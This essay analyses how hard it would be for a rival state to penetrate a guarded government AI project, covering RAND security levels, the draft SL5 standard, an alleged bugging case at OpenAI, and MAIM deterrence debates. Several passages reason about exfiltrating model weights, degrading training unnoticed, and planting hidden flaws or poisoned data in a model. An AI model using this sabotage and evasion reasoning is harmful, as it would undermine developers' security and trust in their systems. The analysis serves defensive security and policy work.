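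Strong protection against one route doesn't make up for weakness against another. Good encryption, for example, won't stop a bribed administrator. To address this, RAND recommends eight independent layers of security at SL5, up from four at SL4. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance of getting past each layer, they would get through four layers one time in 16 and eight layers one time in 256. An insider whose job already took them past five of the eight would succeed one time in eight.

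RAND's other SL5 measures include keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, supervising everyone who goes near them, and buying equipment only from extremely reliable suppliers or making it in-house. RAND also puts security ahead of keeping the system running. For example, engineers could not connect an outside device to find the fault in an isolated machine, even if it failed at a critical moment.

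In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". One difficulty was that companies have to offer their models to customers online. A state-run project could avoid that problem by having no public customers, though its own researchers would still need to use the models.

### What RAND's scores measure

RAND estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each level of attacker. The estimates came from interviews and workshops with 32 experts, including 14 employees of leading AI companies and six government national security staff.

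RAND told the experts to imagine an average technology company with ordinary security, roughly SL1, so the scores do not measure how easily a state could enter a guarded project. The only exception was routes that consist of beating a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, for which the experts assumed the defense was present. An attack also counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A high score for bribery would therefore mean that a bribe would probably help a spy service at an ordinary company. It would be a poor guide to a site where security staff vet everyone, two people must approve each sensitive command, and nobody can carry a drive out.

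The scores are also rough averages of opinion. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers, but disagreed much more about human sources, break-ins, tampered supplies and the most capable states, the threats that matter most to an isolated project.

Experts disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a level 5 operation. SL5 is therefore based on considered judgment about what should work rather than on tests against real spy services.

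RAND thinks its estimates may understate the danger, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. But RAND also notes that a company has a much harder time defending itself if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against it at home. A state-run project would normally have those services on its side.

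### Why ideas leak more easily than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, with 20 experts, adapted the same method to cover research ideas and identified 44 routes. The six new ones include drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, learning them from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

The experts rated human sources as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Many leaks from people don't require a spy service to recruit anyone. A researcher may say too much at a conference or describe a problem to a friend at another company. According to the report, even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

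These ratings follow the 2024 method, so they too are a poor guide to a guarded project. A government could keep its researchers away from conferences and foreign travel, which would leave fewer chances for careless talk. It could do less to stop someone from deliberately passing on an idea they had memorized.

The main defense that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentation. Suppose 200 researchers know a new training method, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of passing on everything they know. If leaks are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that the whole method will leak within a year. Suppose instead that the project splits the method into four parts and shares each part with a different group of 50 researchers. The chance that some part will leak is still 18 percent, but the chance that all four will leak in the same year is less than one in 100,000.

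Real projects can't fully separate what each team knows. Somebody has to understand how the parts fit together, and that person becomes an attractive target for spies. Researchers who can't discuss their work also repeat one another's mistakes. A coding assistant with access to all of a project's code may also show one team another team's secrets.

The RAND paper predicts that protection at the top two levels will change how an organization works from day to day. It lists isolated and shielded buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on travel and communication. It predicts that protecting ideas will conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights does, because nearly everything researchers write and say contains ideas.

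### The draft SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed rules. The draft uses RAND's definition of a level 5 attacker. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs, and leaves most routine security to later versions.

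#### The network and the weights

Everything would run on an air-gapped network, but encrypted lines could connect several datacenters and offices to it. As on a classified network, an intruder at one site might be able to reach others.

For that reason the draft puts the weights behind a second barrier, in "weight enclaves", which are isolated parts of the network that each occupy a single site. Only code that has passed testing and has a valid digital signature can run there. Researchers can't run commands interactively in an enclave, so they have to experiment elsewhere on the network. An intruder who took over a researcher's computer would still be outside the enclave.

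Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave each enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the project's staff need a billion tokens of text, or about four gigabytes, from the model each day. If the hardware allows no more than that, a thief using the whole channel would need 500 days to copy the weights, and one using only 1 percent of it to avoid attention would need about 137 years.

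The limit gives less protection the more the project uses its models. If AI systems did most of the research and their output grew a hundredfold, a thief using the whole channel would need five days to steal the weights, and one using 1 percent of it would need 500. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest trimming the outputs, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, but they haven't yet set a figure for the limit. Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

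No workable limit on outgoing data would stop someone from sending out a sentence about how a training run had gone. The project would also have to use encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit. Encryption protects a stolen drive as long as the thief doesn't have the key, but guards would have to get used to seeing drives full of weights leave the building.

#### Buildings and people

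The draft bases its rooms on the American rules for rooms where staff handle the most sensitive intelligence. The draft's rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through paired doors that let in one group at a time. The draft forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Shielding around the racks that hold the weights would cut the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion, which should defeat laboratory methods of picking up a computer's stray emissions.

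At least two authorized people must be present in these rooms at all times, and two must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Staff from the most thoroughly vetted group must constantly escort repair crews and other visitors and log what they do. These rules make it hard for one disloyal person to act alone, if the second person understands what the first is doing. An escort who knows nothing about cooling systems may mistake a technician's installation of an implant for a repair.

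The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills out a detailed background form modeled on the US government's, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. Security staff repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Depending on their level, employees must report foreign contacts, announce their travel or accept limits on where they can work afterward.

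#### Chips, other equipment and data

The project would rank its suppliers by importance and assess them continuously. It would X-ray and test critical parts before first use and again later. Each encrypted line between sites would need at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a weakness in one company's product would not expose the traffic. A rival copying the CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG would then have to control both companies.

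AI chips are harder to secure. The draft requires chips that run only signed code and that prevent the rest of the computer from accessing their memory, even if an intruder controls that computer. Chipmakers have to build in these features from the start, so customers need to request them years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues report that current products don't meet these requirements. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attack. An attacker who altered the chips during manufacture could bypass every other safeguard.

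All outside data would first go to a physically separate staging area. Software would screen it for material that could corrupt a model, and people would review what the software flagged. According to the paper, however, even the best screening available would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

### What a government could add

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data, or whether long-distance links can withstand a capable state even with two encryption devices. They also question the value of letting a company's own security chief certify its buildings.

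A government could help most with vetting. It can check applicants against intelligence files that companies may not see, and it can follow up suspicions with surveillance. It could also send independent inspectors, use encryption equipment certified for government secrets, and buy some components from suppliers it already trusts with military work. But official vetting also cleared the spies Klaus Fuchs and Ana Montes. More legal power would let investigators see more of a person's past, but it might not reveal beliefs the person had kept private.

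Government control would do less to close the technical gaps. A state project would face the same unsolved problem with malicious data, and unless its country made advanced chips, it would have to buy them from abroad. It could avoid long-distance links by putting everything in one place, but that site would need enough electricity for the whole project and would give a rival a single target for a physical attack.

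The agreement among these plans is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same few specialists keep reappearing. Sella Nevo co-wrote both RAND reports, and the SL5 draft takes its definition of the attacker from the first one.

### What AI companies were doing in 2026

Security practices are easier to observe at companies than at government sites. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a few private companies do most of the world's AI development but face state threats that no single company can handle.

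#### The recording device at OpenAI

The best-documented suspected case of spying at one of these companies took place at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint. On about September 30, 2026, staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that it had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted.

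The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national who had worked at the company since July 2025, on October 9. Security cameras had recorded him on several earlier dates near a room where executives often discussed unreleased research, technical progress and dealings with the government. He had no authority to attend meetings there.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, but the case has not established that he worked for a state. As of mid-October, he did not face an espionage charge, and the government had not said whether he acted alone, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

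Prosecutors have since alleged closer links to Saudi Arabia. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), they say he was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the United States in October. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that he planned to fly there himself. According to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), prosecutors had also said by late November that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents. These are still allegations, and the official could have bought the tickets for reasons unrelated to spying.

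If prosecutors are right, OpenAI found the recorder after about two days, but the person who planted it had by then worked there for more than a year. The complaint concerns a company office, so it provides little evidence about a guarded site. The draft SL5 rules would have banned the recorder and any phone that could photograph a document, but they apply only to rooms that hold protected information. A project might guard its datacenter closely while its leaders discussed the results in an ordinary boardroom. The boardroom would then be the better target for a state that only wanted to know how far the project had got.

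#### Help from the intelligence services

AI companies have begun hiring people with experience of state espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. The head of Strider, which sells intelligence about threats from states, says in the article that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in saying this, but the hiring suggests that AI companies are also worried about state espionage.

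Former intelligence officers know how spy services approach people, so they may recognize an approach that an ordinary security team would miss. But they no longer have their old agencies' files or legal powers. Gekker and colleagues therefore call for the government to share secret warnings with AI companies and adapt its vetting for their most sensitive jobs. Their paper draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. The participants gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that some of the recommendations could bring the company business, though it doesn't sell government vetting or secret warnings.

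The US government already gives companies some help. FBI director Kash Patel said after Alfozan's arrest that the bureau considers protecting American AI one of its highest counterintelligence priorities. But in that case, OpenAI's own staff found the recorder. A state-run project could have counterintelligence officers on site from the start, with the authority to search offices and question staff before anyone found a device.

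## How hard would it be to enter such a project and stay hidden?

A state-run AI project with counterintelligence officers on site would be harder to enter than an ordinary AI company, but how much harder depends on the intruder's purpose. The table compares the four purposes, assuming the project is isolated, vets its staff thoroughly and limits outgoing data. The last column is a judgment based on the case history.

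| Purpose | What the intruder must reach | Communication needed | How long access must last | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how far the project has got | A person who knows the results, or a machine that holds reports | A few sentences out, often enough to be timely | Years | Hard, but the most achievable |
| Copying the weights | The few machines that hold them | Terabytes out | Until the copy is complete | Very hard while the data limits hold |
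| Degrading training unnoticed | The code, data or machines used in training | None, though reports would help | Months, through repeated investigations | Possible briefly, hard to keep up |
| Disrupting the project on command | Systems that many machines depend on | An order in, and ideally a sign that the implant still works | Until the order comes | The hardest to rely on |

### Learning how far the project has got

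Many people on a large project, including managers who never work with the weights, know roughly how it is going and can sum it up in a few sentences. A source who memorized what she read, as Ana Montes did, could therefore report on the project even if guards stopped every memory stick.

Timing is a bigger problem. The advance that most worries supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. David Abecassis warns in *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),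 that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond.

A source who reported every three weeks, about as often as Montes did, would deliver news ten days old on average. That delay would hardly matter if the recursion took a year, but if it took two weeks, the warning could arrive after the recursion had ended. An implant with a live connection would be faster, but it would also create more traffic for the security team to find.

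A spy service also has to know what to look for. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and datacenters are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm or more efficient learning from data could matter just as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies spent on their leading models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The episode suggests that intelligence agencies can miss an important advance when they are watching the wrong things, which makes a source inside more valuable. But DeepSeek was not a sealed government project, so its case is little evidence of how hard such a project would be to enter.

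Even a well-placed source could be wrong. Abecassis notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise describes assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. A spy who copied every internal report would therefore learn what the project's managers believed, which might be wrong. Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that understated its progress.

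A capable state would probably have a fair chance of learning a project's broad progress over several years, but its chance of getting a reliable warning in time to act is much lower.

### Copying the weights

In the earlier SL5 example, stealing the weights over the network would take 500 days, because they filled two terabytes and only four gigabytes a day could leave.

Stealing the model would be even harder if the project retrained it every 90 days and deleted the old version. Pieces of different versions can't be combined, so the thief would have to take more than 22 gigabytes a day, over five times the whole allowance. The thief would have more time if the project kept old versions in storage, though those would gradually lose their value.

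However, a government builds such a model to use it, and its armed forces and intelligence agencies may want copies at their own sites. If each site had an independent 3 percent chance per year of losing its copy, ten sites would have a 26 percent chance per year of losing at least one. A thief would look for the site with the weakest security, which might be far from the laboratory that trained the model.

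Theft from a company looks much easier. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney are skeptical of MAIM but write that China very likely could steal an American model if it wanted to. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, new AI datacenters are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It adds that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years.

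A state that plans to steal a rival's model also has a reason not to sabotage the project. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies do the pioneering work and then put the results to better use. In that case, spying would be a priority, and an attack that set the Americans back would be counterproductive.

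### Degrading training unnoticed

Training runs can give unpredictable results even without interference. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as cover for sabotage, since engineers might blame a poor result on bad luck.

But according to MIRI's essay, developers track a model's performance during training so closely that they would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. They could then return to a copy saved before the interference began, so they would lose time but not the whole run.

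If a project saved a copy of its model every day and took ten days to notice a fault, each episode of sabotage would set it back about ten days. An attacker who wanted to delay the project by six months would have to do this 18 times, and each episode would give the engineers another reason to investigate. If the engineers had an independent 10 percent chance of tracing each fault to sabotage, the attacker would have only a 15 percent chance of completing all 18 undetected.

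This calculation covers only faults that show up in the measurements. A hidden flaw that changed the model's behavior in rare situations might pass every routine check, leaving the engineers no reason to go back to an earlier copy. But such a flaw would not slow the project, so it would suit a state that wanted the finished model to fail at a critical moment more than one that wanted to gain time.

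Abecassis also describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. This is weak evidence, because Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is limited, and a game's outcome depends on what its designers and players assume about sabotage.

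### Disrupting the project on command

Stopping a project for a few hours would achieve little. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney counts Chinese attacks as successful only if they delay American AI development by at least six months, which seems a reasonable minimum for a government hoping to prevent a breakthrough.

Past cyber operations have rarely come close to that. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 cut electricity for hours at most. MIRI's essay argues that an attack designed to destroy AI hardware would have to work on different kinds of machines run by different operators, and that staff could limit the damage by turning off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a datacenter or move its training elsewhere. A project that kept everything on one site would be easier to disrupt because all its machines would depend on the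 same power and cooling.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, concludes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. According to Sulmeyer's summary of the work, attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complex secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. AI should mainly relieve the shortage of experts. More experts could build better implants, but they still couldn't tell whether a silent implant had survived the last server replacement.

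This makes disruption on command the least dependable use of hidden access. A state might hold such access for years and then find that using it delays the project by only a few days.

### What carries over from Natanz and the Manhattan Project

Natanz is the best-known case of a state sabotaging an isolated site, but it was a stable industrial target. Stuxnet took about five years to develop, and its developers could expect the plant to keep using the same types of centrifuge and controller. An AI project changes its software daily and its hardware every few years. If it replaced a third of its machines each year, chosen at random, only 13 percent of the originals would remain after five years. An implant tied to one machine would probably be gone, and code written for the old system might not work on the new one.

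The same changes give an intruder more chances to get in, with every delivery, software update and visiting technician. Unfamiliar code also attracts less attention on a site where engineers add new code all day. Someone judging by Natanz would therefore probably overestimate both how easily an implant would survive in an AI project and how hard it would be to get one in.

The damage would also be easier to repair. Iran had to build new centrifuges to replace broken ones, whereas an AI project can reload a saved model. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected at Natanz. An attack that affected the same share of a project's AI chips would slow the project a little without stopping it.

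The Manhattan Project grew so quickly, and needed skilled people so badly, that vetting suffered and spies such as George Koval got in. A government that thought it was in a race for superintelligence would feel the same pressure to hire quickly. If ten hostile applicants applied, and vetting had an independent 95 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one got in would be about 40 percent. If haste cut the chance of catching each applicant to 80 percent, that figure would rise to about 89 percent.

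Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an American crash program would need many Chinese nationals. If the project excluded them, it would lose some of its best researchers. If it hired them, it would have to check their backgrounds in China without the Chinese government's help. Nationality is also a poor test of loyalty, since Montes and Theodore Hall were both Americans who spied for foreign governments.

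A project that begins inside a company would take its staff, code and machines from an organization with much weaker security, and an intruder already there might come with them. IAPS points out that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features have to be there from the start. The Manhattan Project built its main sites new, so it at least did not have to search old ones.

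The comparison may overstate the human risk. If AI systems took over much of the research, the project could employ fewer scientists, and a spy service would have fewer people to recruit. Engineers can also log computer activity far more completely than wartime guards could record conversations, so investigators would have more evidence to examine once they suspected somebody.

### A chain of four chances

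The rough calculation below combines these considerations. Each number is the chance that an intruder completes one of four tasks, given that the intruder has completed those above it. The two columns show illustrative values that an optimistic and a pessimistic intruder might assume.

| Link in the chain | Favorable to the intruder | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reach | 0.7 | 0.3 |
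| Channel | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Survival | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| All four | 0.31 | 0.013 |
| At least one success in five independent attempts | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The chance of all four is the product of the inputs. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is one minus the fifth power of the chance that a single attempt fails.

The favorable and unfavorable estimates for each of the four links differ by at most a factor of 2.7, but these differences multiply, so the chances of success for a single attempt differ by a factor of 25. Two sensible analysts could easily disagree this much about each link, because the public evidence leaves out most failures and an unknown number of successes. Their advice to a government would then range from expecting access after a few tries to not counting on access at all.

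The five-attempt figures are also too high, because attempts on the same project are not independent. They all face the same guards, network design and counterintelligence service. If an intruder thinks the favorable and unfavorable columns are equally likely to be right, one attempt has a 16 percent chance of success. Five independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. But if the same column is right for all five, the chance is the average of 85 and 6 percent, or 45 percent. It is lower because further attempts can't help much if the project is very well defended.

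Failures can also alert the defender. Suppose the favorable inputs were right at first, but the first failure led the project to tighten its security until the unfavorable ones applied. Five attempts would then have a 35 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 85 percent if the attempts were independent. An intruder can also learn from a failure, which raises the chance again, but only if they find out what went wrong.

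The inputs also depend on the intruder's purpose. Even in the unfavorable case, an intruder who only wanted news of the project's progress could approach many more people and get the answer out by word of mouth. Raising reach to 0.7 and the channel to 0.8, with entry and survival unchanged, gives a chance of 0.06, nearly five times the original against the same defenses. For stealing the weights, the channel alone might fall well below 0.4.

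Delaney has published a different chain of probability estimates, for MAIM as a whole. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay the American effort by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying them gives about 25 percent. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, but also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response, so the second step depends partly on the third. The second step covers everything from cyberattacks to missiles, so it does not estimate the chance of hidden access.

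### Is access as easy as MAIM assumes?

MAIM's critics mostly accept that access to companies is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues assume. Arnold calls security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax", much as Hendrycks and Khoja do. The two sides disagree about whether access would stay easy once a government took security seriously, and whether it would reveal or achieve enough.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large and possibly state-backed AI projects to have much better security than today's. They argue that if such projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In an October 2026 paper with Rendall, they still consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI program.

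Hendrycks and Khoja argue that defending every weak point would take so much time and effort that it would put the defender at a disadvantage in the AI race. They think the largest datacenters are too big and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. They would also see it as a sign of hostile intent if a rival hardened its project and refused inspections.

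This is partly convincing, because strict security does slow research, and a project that depends on imported chips has a weakness that security can't remove. But a rival can block chip supplies or detect a datacenter's heat without access to the project's network. These arguments therefore support the claim that a rival could hurt a guarded project, but offer little support for the claim that it could get inside unnoticed. The lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja describe is at companies, and the SL5 Task Force hopes companies will be able to fix it by 2028 or 2029. Even if access is easy now, it may not be by the time it matters most.

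Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, partly supports the other side. He argues that an AI project has so many points of attack that protecting most of them may achieve little, since the attacker can choose among the rest. This applies best to disruption, where damage at any of several points might be enough. A thief who wants the weights has to reach one of the few places that hold them, where the defender can concentrate its effort.

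The second disagreement is about what an outsider could learn. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, wrote an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr's early 2026 paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields. If so, even a spy with excellent access might never see a single event that called for action.

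Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. That is a fair defense of the policy, but in making it they concede the point about access. They also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which would reduce the need for spying. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't carry out its threat until it sees that its rival has crossed a line, and it can't see that without the inspections.

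MIRI's essay proposes moving the line to something outsiders can watch more easily, such as producing advanced chips or concentrating computing power in datacenters. This would greatly reduce the need for hidden access, since a chip factory or a large datacenter is much harder to conceal than a training result. But states would have to hold back AI development much earlier and give up some of its benefits. Arnold's worry that hardware is an incomplete guide to progress would also apply again.

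Other proposals would make access harder. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure and to harden the rest, while promising not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the AI industry more resilient. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM should want the opposite, including a decision not to pursue SL5, because rivals have less reason to use missiles against a project they can see into and disrupt by cyberattack. Any government would find that policy awkward to adopt, since other states and criminals could exploit the same openings to steal the model weights.

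### Does deterrence need access or only doubt?

A state might deter a rival without having any access, if the rival suspected that it had some. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than the facts do. Hendrycks and Khoja also think ambiguity can deter. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and that no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also think MAIM can work without the victim knowing who sabotaged its project, because the risk of losing the project is itself the deterrent.

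Doubt would arise even if nobody made a threat. Mueller observes that if an attack costs very little, a state has little reason not to try it, however small the chance of success. A government running an AI project should therefore assume that rivals are making many attempts, and it can never prove that they all failed.

Wildeford and Delaney object that a state can't credibly threaten an attack unless it is confident the attack would work. In a made-up example, a government values a successful project at 100 and would lose an investment of 20 if sabotage destroyed it. On average, it gains by continuing unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 83 percent. Even the favorable chain's 31 percent chance of success for one attempt would not make it stop. Leaders who dislike risk might stop sooner, as MIRI's essay acknowledges, but leaders who thought their country's survival depended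 on the project might accept even worse odds.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its AI project because a rival threatens to sabotage it loses about as much as it would if the rival carried out the threat, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. To give the state a reason to stop, the rival has to threaten some further punishment, and an implant in the project's network can't provide much of that.

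Sowing doubt seems to work better when the aim is to make a government distrust what it has built. Delaney suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and either might stop the United States from trusting the model with sensitive military work. Testing can't easily disprove such a claim, because a well-hidden flaw would appear only in situations the testers hadn't thought of. The government might retrain the model from scratch or keep it away from weapons, and either way it would lose time or power. A bluff could work once or twice, but bluffing is so easy that the government would learn to discount such claims unless they came with evidence, such as an accurate detail from inside the project.

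A state that has to stop a rival by a particular date can't rely on creating doubt, because a bluff fails if the rival ignores it. It needs access that it knows works. Secrecy creates a separate danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that, because cyberattacks can be clandestine, a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win, so access that was real but completely hidden wouldn't prevent the conflict and could make it more likely.
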